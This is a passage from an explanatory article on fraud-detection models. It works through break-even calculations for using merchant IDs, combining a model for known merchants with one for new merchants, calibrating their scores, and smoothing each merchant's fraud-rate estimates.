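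(1-q)g - q\ell
$$

This is zero when $q = g/(g+\ell)$. Here the break-even share is 12/26, or about 46%. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 frauds, assuming that both models flag the same number of payments.

| Share of frauds at novel merchants | Caught with the ID | Caught without the ID | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 571 | 477 | +94 |
| 46% | 467 | 466 | About 0 |
| 60% | 426 | 462 | −36 |

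The share of traffic at novel merchants can be much lower than their share of fraud. If fraud is $r$ times as common at novel merchants as at known ones, the break-even share of traffic is

$$
t^* = \frac{g}{g + r\ell}
$$

With equal fraud rates, this is again 46%. If fraud is three times as common at novel merchants, it falls to 12/(12 + 42), or about 22%. An established bank might be well below that level, while a bank entering a new country could start far above it.

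Counting frauds treats a $10 loss and a $10,000 loss as equal. If frauds at new merchants tend to be larger, the bank should calculate the gain and loss in money instead, which would lower the break-even share further.

### Identity for known merchants, behaviour for new ones

A bank can use the model with merchant IDs for payments to known merchants and the model without IDs for payments to novel ones. With the same invented figures, recall would be 60% at known merchants and 45% at novel ones. The bank would catch 585 of 1,000 frauds if 10% of them are at novel merchants, and 510 if 60% are. In both cases, either model alone would catch fewer.

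The two models' scores must be comparable, because the bank ranks all payments together. If one model gives a score of 0.8 to payments with a 10% chance of fraud and the other gives the same score to payments with a 2% chance, the second model's payments will take up too many of the alerts. Engineers can correct this by converting both scores to estimated probabilities of fraud, using separate labelled data for known and novel merchants. A single model trained with ID dropout would avoid combining two sets of scores, but engineers would still have to test it on held-out merchants.

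Merchants also don't change from unknown to known after one payment. A bank can make the transition gradual by keeping each merchant's record outside the encoder and estimating its fraud rate as

$$
\hat{f} = \frac{F + k f_0}{N + k}
$$

where $F$ is the number of confirmed frauds among the merchant's $N$ past payments, $f_0$ is the average fraud rate, and $k$ controls how much evidence it takes to move away from that average. With $f_0$ = 0.12% and $k$ = 1,000:

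| Merchant's record | Raw fraud rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | None | 0.12% |
| 1 fraud in 10 payments | 10% | 0.22% |
| 40 frauds in 1,000 payments | 4% | 2.06% |

The fraud classifier could receive this estimate together with embeddings from an encoder that never received the merchant ID. A new merchant would start with the average rate, so the classifier would have to rely on the customer's behaviour and the merchant's type of business. The bank could update the records every day without retraining the encoder.

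When engineers train the classifier, they should calculate the merchant's record for each payment only from frauds that the bank had confirmed before that payment. Otherwise the record would include information from after the payment. They should also give recent payments more weight, because a merchant with a good record can change owners or start committing fraud.
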